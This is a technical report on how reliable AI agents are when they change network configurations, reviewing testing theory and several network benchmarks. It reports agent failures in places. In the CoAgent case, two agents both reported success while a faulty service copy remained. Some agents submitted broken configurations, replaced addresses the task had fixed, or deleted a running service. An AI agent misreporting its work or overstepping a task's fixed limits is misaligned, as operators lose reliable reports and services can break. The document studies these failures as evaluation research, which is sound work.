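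That calculation is pessimistic because agents can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent corrects nine out of ten, 0.1% of steps remain wrong and 98% of jobs finish without an error. Many of the remaining errors would lead to a useless query or a call to an engineer, neither of which breaks a service. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult jobs, in which case more jobs would finish without one.

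An agent that misreads the network early on may base every later step on the mistake. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its loop, and that some actions can't be undone. An operator should therefore measure the rate of serious errors over complete jobs, because the success rate of individual steps is a poor guide to it.

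### What a checker adds

Two moderately reliable parts can together meet the target, provided they fail independently. For example, if an agent proposes a harmful change 1 time in 100 and a checker misses 1 harmful change in 100, a harmful change reaches the network 1 time in 10,000, which is the target.

The multiplication works only if the checker catches this agent's errors as reliably as it caught the errors in its own tests. But a fifth of the agent's errors might come from an outdated network map that the checker also uses. The checker would miss all of those and 1% of the others, or 20.8% of all errors. About 1 change in 480 would then be harmful, and the operator would have 21 serious errors a year instead of the one it expected.

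Experience with ordinary software suggests that such shared failures are common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program. Each version ran on a million inputs and failed, on average, on 0.07% of them. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

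A network verifier written in ordinary code works very differently from a language model, so the two should share fewer errors, apart from those caused by shared data. A second language model used as a checker may also share the first one's other errors.

The operator could measure the overlap by giving the checker the agent's real mistakes. By the 3/n rule, the checker would have to catch all of about 300 mistakes to show a miss rate below 1%. An agent that errs once in 100 proposals makes 300 mistakes in about 30,000 proposals, so this takes as much testing as trying the agent and checker together. Engineers could plant 300 errors with much less effort, but those might not resemble the ones the agent makes.

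### Where testing runs out

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that the most critical systems need, as did Littlewood and Strigini. Their main example was aircraft control. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years of testing a single copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

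Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a test with no failures. In their model, a system that has run without failure for a time t has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving a further time s, so it has an even chance of running for another t without failure. If we count changes instead of hours, an agent that has made 30,000 changes without a serious error has a 75% chance of making the next 10,000 without one.

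Removing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the rare ones remain after the frequent ones have been found. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time was almost 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

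The target for the example agent is much more modest. One serious error a year is about 1 in 10,000 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. An agent that makes 10,000 changes a year makes about 27 a day. If a trial on an emulated network takes ten minutes, 50 emulators could finish 30,000 trials in about four days. The open-source benchmark *NetConfArena* (2026) already combines emulated networks with automatic tests of an agent's work.

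Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the judge of right answers can be trusted. Sediqin and colleagues' results suggest that this doubt is reasonable. For each of 84 recorded passes, they checked whether the benchmark's own grading supported the result, whether the agent had earned it, whether the agent's report was true, and whether the result was stable. Only 19 met all four criteria.

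The tests also need realistic tasks, and 30,000 realistic changes are three years of this operator's work. If the worst kind of error could cut off emergency calls across a country, the operator might tolerate it once a century. That is one error per million changes, and demonstrating it would take about 3 million trials without such an error, equal to 300 years of the operator's changes. The 1993 argument therefore also applies to network agents when errors are this severe.

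### Reducing what testing has to show

One option is to accept a higher error rate and limit the harm each error can do. The table applies the formula from the start of this section to 10,000 changes a year and 2.6 minutes of allowed downtime.

| Effect of one serious error | Errors the operator can tolerate | Highest rate per change | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers lose service for 50 minutes | One in 19 years | About 1 in 190,000 | About 570,000 |
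| 5% of customers lose service for 50 minutes | One a year | About 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1% of customers lose service for 5 minutes | 52 a year | About 1 in 190 | About 570 |

An operator could get to the last row, and reduce the amount of testing a thousandfold, by letting the agent change only a small area at a time and rolling back quickly when telemetry gets worse. But the operator must also show that the limits and the rollback work, even when the agent's change has disrupted engineers' connection to the router. Nuclear engineers have long followed a similar approach. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, UK guidelines said that assessors should never assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and that plants that needed to be safer had to have separate safety mechanisms.

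Another reply is that nobody judges a system from its test results alone, because engineers also know how the supplier built it and how similar products performed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, is about turning an expert's stated confidence into a cautious claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the expert is wrong, the rate could be anything, and in the worst case the agent would always fail. Under that assumption, the probability of an error on the next change is just over 1%. A short test would rule out an agent that always fails, so tests and expert judgement work better together.

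A good track record is similarly limited as evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will not be reliable enough. The calculation also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

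The operator can also gather evidence in service, starting where mistakes do little harm. At first, engineers might review every proposed change before it is applied and record each one that would have caused an outage. After 3,000 proposals with no such failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That is too high for changes that could affect 5% of customers, but easily low enough for those in the last row of the table. This evidence depends on careful review, because a harmful proposal that an engineer overlooks counts as a success until it causes an outage.

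Littlewood and Strigini mention the option of setting less strict requirements early in a system's life, provided that everyone treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone.

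Operating experience can support very strong claims when there are many copies of a system. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Of these replies, limiting harm seems the most useful for networks because it lowers the standard the other evidence has to meet. An operator can also test a rollback much more directly than it can test an agent's judgement.

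### Perfection or human engineers as the bar

Engineers make mistakes too, so demanding a perfect agent could mean keeping a worse arrangement. If engineers make a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 changes, they make ten a year in the example network. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would fall far short of the target but still halve the number of outages. Littlewood and Strigini make this argument about robotic surgery, where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

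A human error rate per change is hard to find. TM Forum gives no data for its claim that human error causes most outages, and Sifakis and colleagues call engineers' mistakes inevitable without giving a rate. The share of outages that people cause isn't enough to calculate one, because the rate also depends on how many changes they made. If engineers caused 80 of 100 outages, their error rate would be 0.8% if they had made 10,000 changes, but 0.008% if they had made a million. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would be much better than the engineers in the first case and much worse in the second.

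An operator can estimate its baseline from its records by dividing the number of changes that broke a working service by the total number of changes. Ten serious errors in 10,000 changes would suggest a true rate between about 5 and 18 in 10,000. Comparing the agent with the engineers is fair only if both do the same kinds of work under the same checks. The agent will look more reliable than it is if it gets the routine changes and the engineers get the difficult ones.

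Even then, matching engineers' error rate per change may not be good enough. At the same error rate, an agent that makes ten times as many changes will cause ten times as many outages. Its mistakes may also be more alike than those of a group of engineers, because copies of one agent could make the same mistake in every region on the same night. It is therefore better to compare the total harm per year, including the harm on the worst single night.

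## How well do agents change network configurations in tests?

In published tests, network agents fail far more often than once in 10,000 changes, the example operator's limit for serious errors. The best agent in NetConfArena passed 85% of tasks, and the best in NetAgentBench passed 24%. Many of these failures were unfinished jobs, which do less harm than broken services, but the tests rarely distinguish between them.

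### From written answers to running networks

NetConfEval (Changjie Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested whether language models could turn requirements into formal specifications, function calls and router commands. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) describes these as separate translation exercises, in which models did better with the more abstract targets than with raw router commands. A comparison table in *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists 100% correctness on NetConfEval's 3,200 tasks. A benchmark that a model can pass completely no longer helps in choosing between agents, and NetConfEval did not require models to operate a network.

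Reading a configuration is also an unreliable way to tell what it does. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026), language models had to configure two networks that used OSPF internally and exchanged routes over BGP. In the configuration from Google's Gemini, the border routers advertised their own network's routes to the other network but didn't pass on the routes they received, so the routers behind them had no route to the other network. Another configuration didn't pass routes between OSPF and BGP in either direction, and its network numbers differed from those in the diagram. A reader could easily overlook the missing lines, but a test message from one network to the other would fail immediately.

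Comparing an agent's commands with a reference answer doesn't reliably show whether the commands work. Two agents in *NetConfArena* matched the reference text about equally well (0.68 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet one passed 42% of the tasks and the other 74%. Newer benchmarks therefore run the agent's commands on an emulated network and check how the network behaves.

### Safe at every step

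NetArena generates new tasks each time it runs, so a model can't have memorised the answers during training. It has three kinds of task. In capacity planning, the agent writes code that queries or modifies a model of a data centre with 5,493 nodes. In routing repair, it fixes faults in a small emulated network. In the third kind, it corrects rules that stop services from communicating in Kubernetes, software that runs services across many servers.

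To create a repair task, the benchmark builds a healthy network, introduces randomly chosen faults and doesn't tell the agent what they are. The agent succeeds if it restores connectivity, whichever commands it uses. NetArena also measures latency, as running time or the number of steps, and it scores safety separately from success:

SAFE(Q) = 1 if, for every step t from 1 to T, sₜ = E(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) and sₜ ⊨ C_Q; otherwise SAFE(Q) = 0

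Here Q is the task, aₜ₋₁ is an action by the agent, and E is the emulator, which applies that action to the network's previous state sₜ₋₁ to produce the new state sₜ. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and C_Q is the list of constraints for the task. A run is safe only if the network satisfies every constraint after every step. A network under repair starts out broken, so its constraints require the agent's changes to introduce no new problems instead of requiring full connectivity.

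*NetConfArena* scores only the final network, but one of its successful runs shows why the steps matter. The agent had to make a block of addresses unreachable from one router while two others could still reach it. Its first attempt cut off the wrong router and overwrote a setting from the previous turn. The agent noticed this when it checked the routes, undid the change five turns after making it, and then passed every test. On a live network, customers behind the wrong router could have lost a service in the meantime. Under NetArena's formula, such a run would count as correct but unsafe.

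Zhou and colleagues tested five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024. The agents averaged 24% correctness, and even the best stayed below 60%. The paper reports the average inconsistently, with 13% to 38% for large, realistic tasks in its abstract and 44% in its comparison table. These figures are out of date, but the mistakes behind them are still worth testing for. One agent assigned wrong addresses and broke connections that had been working. Another deleted a running service. In the Kubernetes tasks, the GPT-4o agents often made unsafe repairs, while other agents often did nothing even when a safe repair existed.

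The results also show how misleading a small test can be. Zhou and colleagues calculate the 95% confidence interval for a success rate p over N tasks as

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For an agent that succeeds 24% of the time, the interval runs from 17% to 31% with 150 tasks and from 23% to 25% with 5,000. With small task sets, the intervals of different agents overlapped by as much as 85%, so nobody could reliably rank them, but the overlap fell to zero with thousands of tasks. For example, one GPT-4o agent and one Qwen agent looked about equally correct and safe on 150 Kubernetes tasks, but the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe on 2,000.

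This precision applies only to the kinds of task that NetArena generates. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, reran the routing task on a network with one router and six hosts, using five basic faults and the ten possible pairs of them. NetArena can generate many tasks from this setup, but none will include a fault on a network with redundant paths.

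The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, repaired 18% to 77% of the networks. But in 12% to 15% of the tasks, the injected faults had no effect on connectivity, so an agent that did nothing would have passed. Without those tasks, the range was 7% to 73%. Google's Gemma-4-31B did best. The correction matters most for the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano-9B, because more than half of its apparent successes were on tasks that needed no repair.

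Labarta and colleagues also scored each action by how much closer it brought the network to being repaired. If d is the number of broken elements, the value of an action is

a = d(before) − d(after) − 1

An action that repairs one element scores 0, one that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks something scores −2 or less. Useful diagnosis, such as checking the routing table, also scores −1, but the score still separates wasted turns from harmful ones. Models that repaired fewer networks also took harmful actions more often. The same command can repair one network and damage another, so the command alone isn't enough to tell whether an action is harmful.

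### A correct network and a finished job

*NetConfArena*, which researchers at Tsinghua University published in August 2026, uses more realistic equipment than NetArena. Agents configure several emulated routers that run vendors' own software and accept their commands. The researchers turned tasks from manuals, tutorials and practice labs into 96 templates. They made five versions of each template by changing details such as addresses and interfaces, which gave 480 tasks.

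An agent has 20 turns, in which it can read a configuration, change it, run a diagnostic command, wait for the routers to settle, or submit the finished job. Hidden test cases then check the network's behaviour, such as which routes a router advertises and where it sends traffic. The 3,840 recorded runs cover four models, each with and without a thinking mode in which the model reasons at length before acting.

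| Model | Thinking | Test-case score | Tasks passed | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 15.4% | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 50.2% | 14.8% | 35.0% |
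| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 67.5% | 7.9% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 73.1% | 3.3% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 69.2% | 9.8% | 13.1% |

The test-case score is the average share of checks that a network passes, while the pass rate is the share of tasks in which it passes every check. If a network passes nine of a task's ten checks, the task counts as 0.9 toward the score and zero toward the pass rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking scored 0.961 but passed 85.2% of tasks, because its failed runs still passed about three quarters of their checks on average. The pass rate is the better measure for a live network, since a single failed check might mean that a hospital loses its connection.

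Agents with similar scores can also have very different pass rates. Thinking mode raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by only 0.019, but its pass rate rose from 65.6% to 79.4%.

An agent can also correct a network without declaring the job done. In its best setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the network correct in 409 of 480 runs but submitted only 351 of those. In the other 58, about 12% of all runs, it reached the turn limit first. On a live network, the agent might keep changing a configuration that was already right, or a supervising program might roll back a good repair because nobody had confirmed it.

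The opposite mistake, submitting a network that fails at least one check, is worse. The agent did this in 16 runs, so about 96% of its submissions were correct, compared with fewer than half for Qwen3-32B with thinking. An operator who closed a ticket each time Qwen3-32B submitted a network would close most tickets with the fault still present.

### How runs go wrong

Thinking mode helped the three weaker models, but it reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate from 85.2% to 73.8%. In 38 of the 480 runs, the model submitted without having tried to change anything. In some of these runs, it wrote several actions in one turn, although the interface accepts only one. It received an error message and then submitted the task instead of sending the actions one by one. Without those 38 runs, the pass rate is about 80%, so they explain much of the drop but not all of it. Wrong submissions also rose, from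 16 to 47.

An engineer could probably prevent the early submissions with a small change to the software around the model, such as rejecting any submission made before the agent has done any work. But the result shows that a new setting can make an agent less reliable even when the model is unchanged, so it is risky to switch on a feature just because it usually makes models better.

*NetConfArena* groups failures into four kinds, the first of which is a lack of knowledge. In one task, the agent had to summarise routes in RIP, an older routing protocol, so that a router would advertise one large block of addresses instead of many small ones. A single command on the router's interface would have done this. Instead, the agent borrowed a method from BGP and OSPF. It created a static route that discards traffic for the whole block, then tried to feed that route into RIP. The summary never appeared,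 and the extra changes disturbed other RIP settings that the task needed. On a live network, the mistake might have interrupted traffic unrelated to the summary.

Other agents had enough information to act but delayed. In a BGP task, one kept checking the state of its connections and the routes it advertised until it ran out of turns, without setting up all the required connections. A third group stopped early. One run ended after two turns, when the model produced an unreadable action and then submitted, although other models solved the same task completely.

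In the last kind of failure, the agent replaces details that the task has fixed. One agent received link addresses beginning with 192.168 and replaced them with its own addresses beginning with 10. The new configuration was reasonable in itself, but it didn't fit the network the operator had described. This failure seems especially dangerous because the result looks competent, and neighbouring equipment that still uses the old addresses may lose contact with the router. It's also one of the easier failures to stop, because software can compare a proposed change with a list of addresses and identifiers that the agent must not alter.

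An agent that has solved a task can still fail when the details change. In the median setting, 57% of the variation in scores came from differences between versions of the same template, rather than between templates or types of task. Some of this may be randomness in the model's output, which the researchers couldn't separate out because they didn't repeat each version. Either way, one success on a BGP task is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on the same task with different addresses.

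### What a proof about a test guarantees

When two runs get different scores, the cause could be the agent or the test. Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, try to prove that the test is not the cause. They model the test as three finite state machines, each with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, like a traffic light.

The first machine builds the laboratory network from a list of instructions and ends in a "ready" state or an error state. The second represents the network while the agent works on it. A configuration command moves the network from a stable state to a pending one, in which routers exchange messages and recalculate routes. The network then reaches a new stable state, or an error state if this takes too long. Commands that only read data leave the state unchanged. The third machine is a controller that loads the task, starts the network build,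 gives the agent its turns, and checks and scores the result.

The proof of determinism starts from the fact that the same instructions always build the same initial network. In the model, a given command always moves a given network state to the same next state, so each command in a sequence has only one possible result. The same sequence of commands on the same task must therefore produce the same final network and score, and any difference between two runs comes from the agent's choice of commands.

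This guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats each exchange of messages between routers as a single step with one outcome, although real routers exchange messages at slightly different times. It also assumes that the test's diagnostic commands reveal everything that matters about the network. Twabi and colleagues concede that router output can be hard for software to interpret and that, with a short time limit, a network that was about to settle might fail the test. Replaying recorded commands many times and comparing the scores would show whether the guarantee holds in the actual software.

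The second guarantee is that every test ends. Its total time is at most

T_total + |P| × T_obs

where T_total is the agent's time limit, |P| is the number of properties to check, and T_obs is the longest time a check can take. With the benchmark's 30-minute limit and, say, 20 checks of 10 seconds each, no test could last longer than 33 minutes and 20 seconds. The proof doesn't show that the agent will have achieved anything by then.

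Twabi and colleagues also test whether a successful configuration still works when someone applies the same commands again, as an agent might after losing its connection halfway through a change. In their example, a set of OSPF commands first makes every interface passive, so that it stops looking for neighbours, and then reactivates the one that needs a neighbour. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working one it may briefly cut the link to the neighbour and interrupt traffic.

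The benchmark has five tasks: one basic, two intermediate and two expert. The paper describes 25 repetitions of each task, but its totals and percentages are consistent with 15 repetitions, or 75 runs per model.

| Model | Average score | Fully successful runs | Runs with a "meltdown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.508 | 24.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 0.310 | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.231 | 6.7% | 21.3% |
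| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.221 | 5.3% | 24.0% |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its runs on the basic RIP task, 13% on the two OSPF tasks and 17% on the two expert BGP tasks. The other models almost never succeeded beyond the basic task. Twabi and colleagues attribute the difficulty with OSPF to its long chain of dependencies, in which an early addressing mistake breaks the areas and neighbour relationships that depend on those addresses.

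A "meltdown" is any of five warning signs, such as repeating the same command four times in a row or issuing three destructive commands in a span of five. GPT-5 had the most meltdowns, partly because it persisted longer than some of the other models. Llama-3.3 had the fewest, but this isn't reassuring because it averaged under four turns per run and usually stopped before it could do much harm or good.

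The average scores are much harder to interpret than the success rate. Each is the mean of three parts: the share of required properties achieved, whether the configuration survives being applied twice, and the share of commands that are valid. By that formula, an agent that issued only valid read commands and changed nothing would score at least 0.333, which is higher than the average for three of the four models.

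### Why the scores disagree

The gap between the 85% and 24% scores doesn't measure progress between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the two benchmarks differ in tasks, router software, limits and tools. *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), presented at an IETF meeting in July 2026, says that projects use incompatible tasks, test cases and metrics, which makes their results difficult to compare. Du and colleagues propose a shared format for tasks and tests.

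An agent's tools can affect its performance as much as its model does. In a small experiment by Bracciale and colleagues, an agent that typed commands into a raw shell failed a task in all six runs. The agent succeeded in all six, at about a tenth of the cost, when it used the same model and network but worked through an interface that accepted structured service requests, checked them and could roll them back. If the interface made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. They also cite OperAID, a benchmark for repairing 5G core networks, in which access to tools for observing the network raised an agent's success rate from 11% to 61%. An operator can't expect an agent to match its benchmark score unless the operator also adopts the benchmark's tools.

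None of the scores published with the three benchmarks comes from a model released in the second half of 2026, so they probably understate what the best current agents can do. It is hard to say by how much, especially because Rabanser and colleagues found that general-purpose agents had improved much more in accuracy than in consistency.

*NetConfArena* and *NetAgentBench* also report no results for human engineers on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether an 85% pass rate is better or worse than an engineer would achieve in 20 turns without a colleague's help.

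### What a pass leaves unchecked

*NetConfArena* derives its test cases from the operator's request and checks for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. The paper acknowledges that a configuration could pass every test while leaking routes or breaking connections outside the task.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to connect a new clinic to a hospital. The tests check that the clinic and the hospital can reach each other and that traffic takes the right path. The agent does this by passing all of one router's routes to another, which also opens a path from the clinic to a payment system. Every test passes because none checks that the clinic can't reach the payment system. More test cases would help, but far more things should stay the same than should change. The researchers plan to add network verifiers, but these would also check only the properties that someone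 had stated.

The emulated networks also contain little that an agent could break by accident. According to Bracciale and colleagues, a large production network may run up to about 100 kinds of service at once and have between 100,000 and a million configuration items. Services share addresses, identifiers and global settings, so a change for one customer can affect another. To make such accidents possible, Bracciale and colleagues built a test network with about ten kinds of service, each with thousands of rules or settings.

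The researchers' agents caused no damage to existing services through any interface, even when the researchers injected faults. The researchers attribute this more to the network's strict separation between customers than to caution in the agents' behavior. The evidence is also limited, since the largest of these experiments had 20 runs per interface. By the 3/n rule, 20 runs without damage are compatible with damage in as many as 15% of changes.

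Size is another difference. NetAgentBench's RIP and OSPF networks have four or five routers, and *NetConfArena* also uses small networks. *RoutingBench* (2026) tests agents on much larger ones, but only on analysing the effects of routing changes, not on making them. It sets an agent's limit at the network size where a quarter of the tasks either take more than an hour or exceed the amount of text the model can handle. GPT-5.4 reached that limit at 50,000 routers. An agent probably needs to be able to analyse a network of that size to foresee what its changes will do, but it might still configure the network badly.

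The tests leave out some of the hardest parts of a live change. *NetConfArena* doesn't test rollback, equipment from several vendors, or old configurations that conflict with the new goal. It checks the network after it has settled, so it doesn't measure congestion or brief interruptions while routes are changing. Zhou and colleagues add that real networks have noisy measurements, missing instruments and hidden dependencies that an emulator can't fully reproduce. They say that success in NetArena doesn't show that an agent is ready for deployment. Failure is more informative, because if an agent breaks a small, well-documented network with a single router, an operator has good reason not to let it change a larger one.

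## Does an agent stay reliable when the network is mixed, changing or badly reported?

An agent's test score is an average over the tasks in the test, so its success rate in service can fall even if nobody changes the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of common tasks and 60% of rare ones. On a network where 90% of tasks are common, its overall success rate is 91.5%:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915

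The operator then takes over a company that uses another vendor's routers, and rare tasks rise from 10% of the work to 40%:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81

The failure rate has risen from 8.5% to 19%, although the agent is just as good at each kind of task as before. An operator could have predicted this before the takeover from separate scores for common and rare tasks, but not from the average alone.

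Live conditions can also make each task harder. The agent may encounter unfamiliar equipment, the network may change while the agent works, or the tickets and telemetry may be wrong.

### Mixed equipment and large networks

Equipment from different vendors can respond differently to what looks like the same instruction. When a router has two routes to the same addresses, it uses a ranking to choose between them. By default, Cisco's routers rank a route that an engineer entered by hand above one learned through OSPF, while Huawei's routers rank the OSPF route higher. An agent whose knowledge comes mainly from Cisco's manuals might add a manual route to a Huawei router to steer traffic away from a faulty link. The router would accept the command, but the traffic would keep using the faulty link.

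*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on networks with equipment from Huawei, Cisco, H3C and others. Fifteen telecom experts turned real maintenance cases into 234 tasks. In 126 of them, the agent must name the faulty device, the faulty part and the cause, and in the other 108 it must work out the path that traffic takes. The agents send commands and receive recorded replies from real devices, so they can investigate but can't change anything.

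| Agent software and model | Correct causes, all tasks | One vendor and device type | Several vendors or device types | Correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 66.7% | 39.1% | 88.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 56.4% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| HermesAgent, Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 46.2% | 16.1% | 40.7% |
| HermesAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 28.2% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| Human experts | 81.0% | Not reported | Not reported | 96.3% |

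Every agent found the cause less often when a task involved several vendors or device types. But the two groups contain different tasks, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. Claude Code did better at finding paths on the more mixed networks (48%) than on the less mixed (19%), which suggests that these other differences matter a good deal.

The agents usually knew how to query the devices but made mistakes interpreting the replies. Of GPT-5.5's 66 failures to find the cause, 28 left out at least one fault, 23 named the wrong kind of fault, and 13 named the right kind in the wrong place. In one case, the agent stopped after finding a firewall rule that blocked a user and missed a second fault in another device's route filter. In another, it identified the correct firewall but reported an OSPF error instead of the actual fault, a disabled standby protocol. An agent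 with write access might have changed a working OSPF configuration and left the standby protocol off.

These scores may understate what the agents could do on real equipment. An answer counts only if every part is correct, and the simulator rejects some commands that would have given the same evidence as the ones the experts chose. The experts did much better than the agents, but took 40 to 60 minutes per task.

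Network size also causes problems for agents. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes NIKA, a benchmark that injects faults into emulated networks. Its 640 incidents combine 54 kinds of fault with data centre, campus, internet provider and other networks. The agent has to detect a problem, locate it and name the cause, and the software compares its answers with the injected fault. The researchers ran three models twice on 150 incidents and published more than 900 traces of what the agents read, reasoned and did.

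| Model | Detected a fault | Located it | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

When the researchers increased the average network size from 11 to 101 nodes, fault detection stayed fairly stable, but the agents located faults and identified their causes less often. A lost connection is about as easy to notice in a large network as in a small one, but more devices could have caused it in the large one. The two GPT-5 models also had to process nearly twice as much text. Agents in NetArena also scored low on large, realistic tasks.

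GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of resource contention problems, such as overloaded equipment. For contention problems, it often stopped at a vague explanation like "link unstable", even though counters showed corrupted packets or overflowing queues.

A better procedure can help. *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a fixed order of checks, from physical connections up to applications, and 15 written guides to families of faults. On 523 NIKA incidents, the agent scored 0.77 for finding causes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed causes and false ones. Claude Code with the same model, Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.55, and a simpler agent with GPT-5 scored 0.40. The researchers had developed SADE on a different network, but the incidents they used there covered 36 of NIKA's 54 kinds of fault. The result therefore shows that the procedure carries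 over to new networks, but it is weaker evidence of how the procedure copes with new faults.

### When the network changes during the work

An agent can take minutes to read, reason and act, so its information may be out of date by the time it makes a change. Two agents can then cause an outage together, even though either change would have been correct on its own.

Suppose a hospital has two links to an operator's network. Agent A has to shut down link 1 for maintenance, and agent B has to shut down link 2 because it is producing errors.

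| Time | What happens | Link 1 | Link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | A checks that link 2 can carry the traffic | Up | Up |
| 02:00:05 | B checks that link 1 can carry the traffic | Up | Up |
| 02:00:20 | A shuts down link 1 | Down | Up |
| 02:00:25 | B shuts down link 2 | Down | Down |

The hospital is now cut off. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have seen that a link was already down and waited. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives a formal definition of this error. Agent B acts on stale state if

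r_B < w_A < w_B

and the value that B read differs from the one A wrote. Here r_B is the time when B reads the state of link 1, w_A is the time when A changes it, and w_B is the time when B makes its own change. In the example, these are 5, 20 and 25 seconds after two o'clock.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a real case of this kind on a Kubernetes cluster. One agent had to repair services running a faulty software version, and another had to create a trial copy of one of them. The second agent read the version number before the repair, so it copied the faulty version. The first agent had listed the services to repair before the copy existed, so it missed the copy. Both agents reported success. No alarm went off because the copy was not yet running, but it was ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release.

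Agents without coordination passed 13% of trials on ten workloads that the researchers chose because agents would conflict. The result shows that accurate individual agents aren't enough when they share a system. However, the workloads were server tasks, and the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work.

Databases' long-standing methods for preventing this suit agents poorly. One locks everything a program has read until the program finishes, which is acceptable when the work takes milliseconds, but an agent might block others for minutes. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, locking removed almost all the time saved by running agents in parallel. Another checks at the end whether anything has changed and, if so, restarts the work. This was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 83% more text.

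CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the language model decides whether its plan is still valid. This was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, with accuracy within 5% of that method's. But with a cheap model, the agent misjudged whether a notice mattered in 5% of trials, which is too often for the hospital's links. A safer rule for that case would be "shut down link 2 only if link 1 is up", with ordinary software checking the condition and applying the change as a single step. People can write such a rule only for a dependency they have foreseen.

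Network changes can also mislead an agent that works alone. After a configuration change, routers inside one network often settle on new routes within seconds, but BGP can take minutes. An agent that checks too early may conclude that a good repair has failed and undo it.

Traffic also changes during the day. If each of the hospital's two links can carry 10 gigabits per second and carries 3 at night, either one can handle the traffic of both. If each carries 7 in the evening, shutting one down overloads the other.

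Software updates gradually make an agent's knowledge outdated. Written guides like SADE's depend on command names, output formats and default settings, any of which a vendor can change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) collects 107 similar changes from public software registries and release notes. If an update renames an error counter, an agent that finds no value under the old name might wrongly conclude that there are no errors.

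### When the information is missing or wrong

Telemetry may be old or incomplete. If a monitoring system reads a link's state every five minutes and the link fails one minute after a reading, the link appears healthy for another four minutes. An agent that repeats its query during that time gets the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation.

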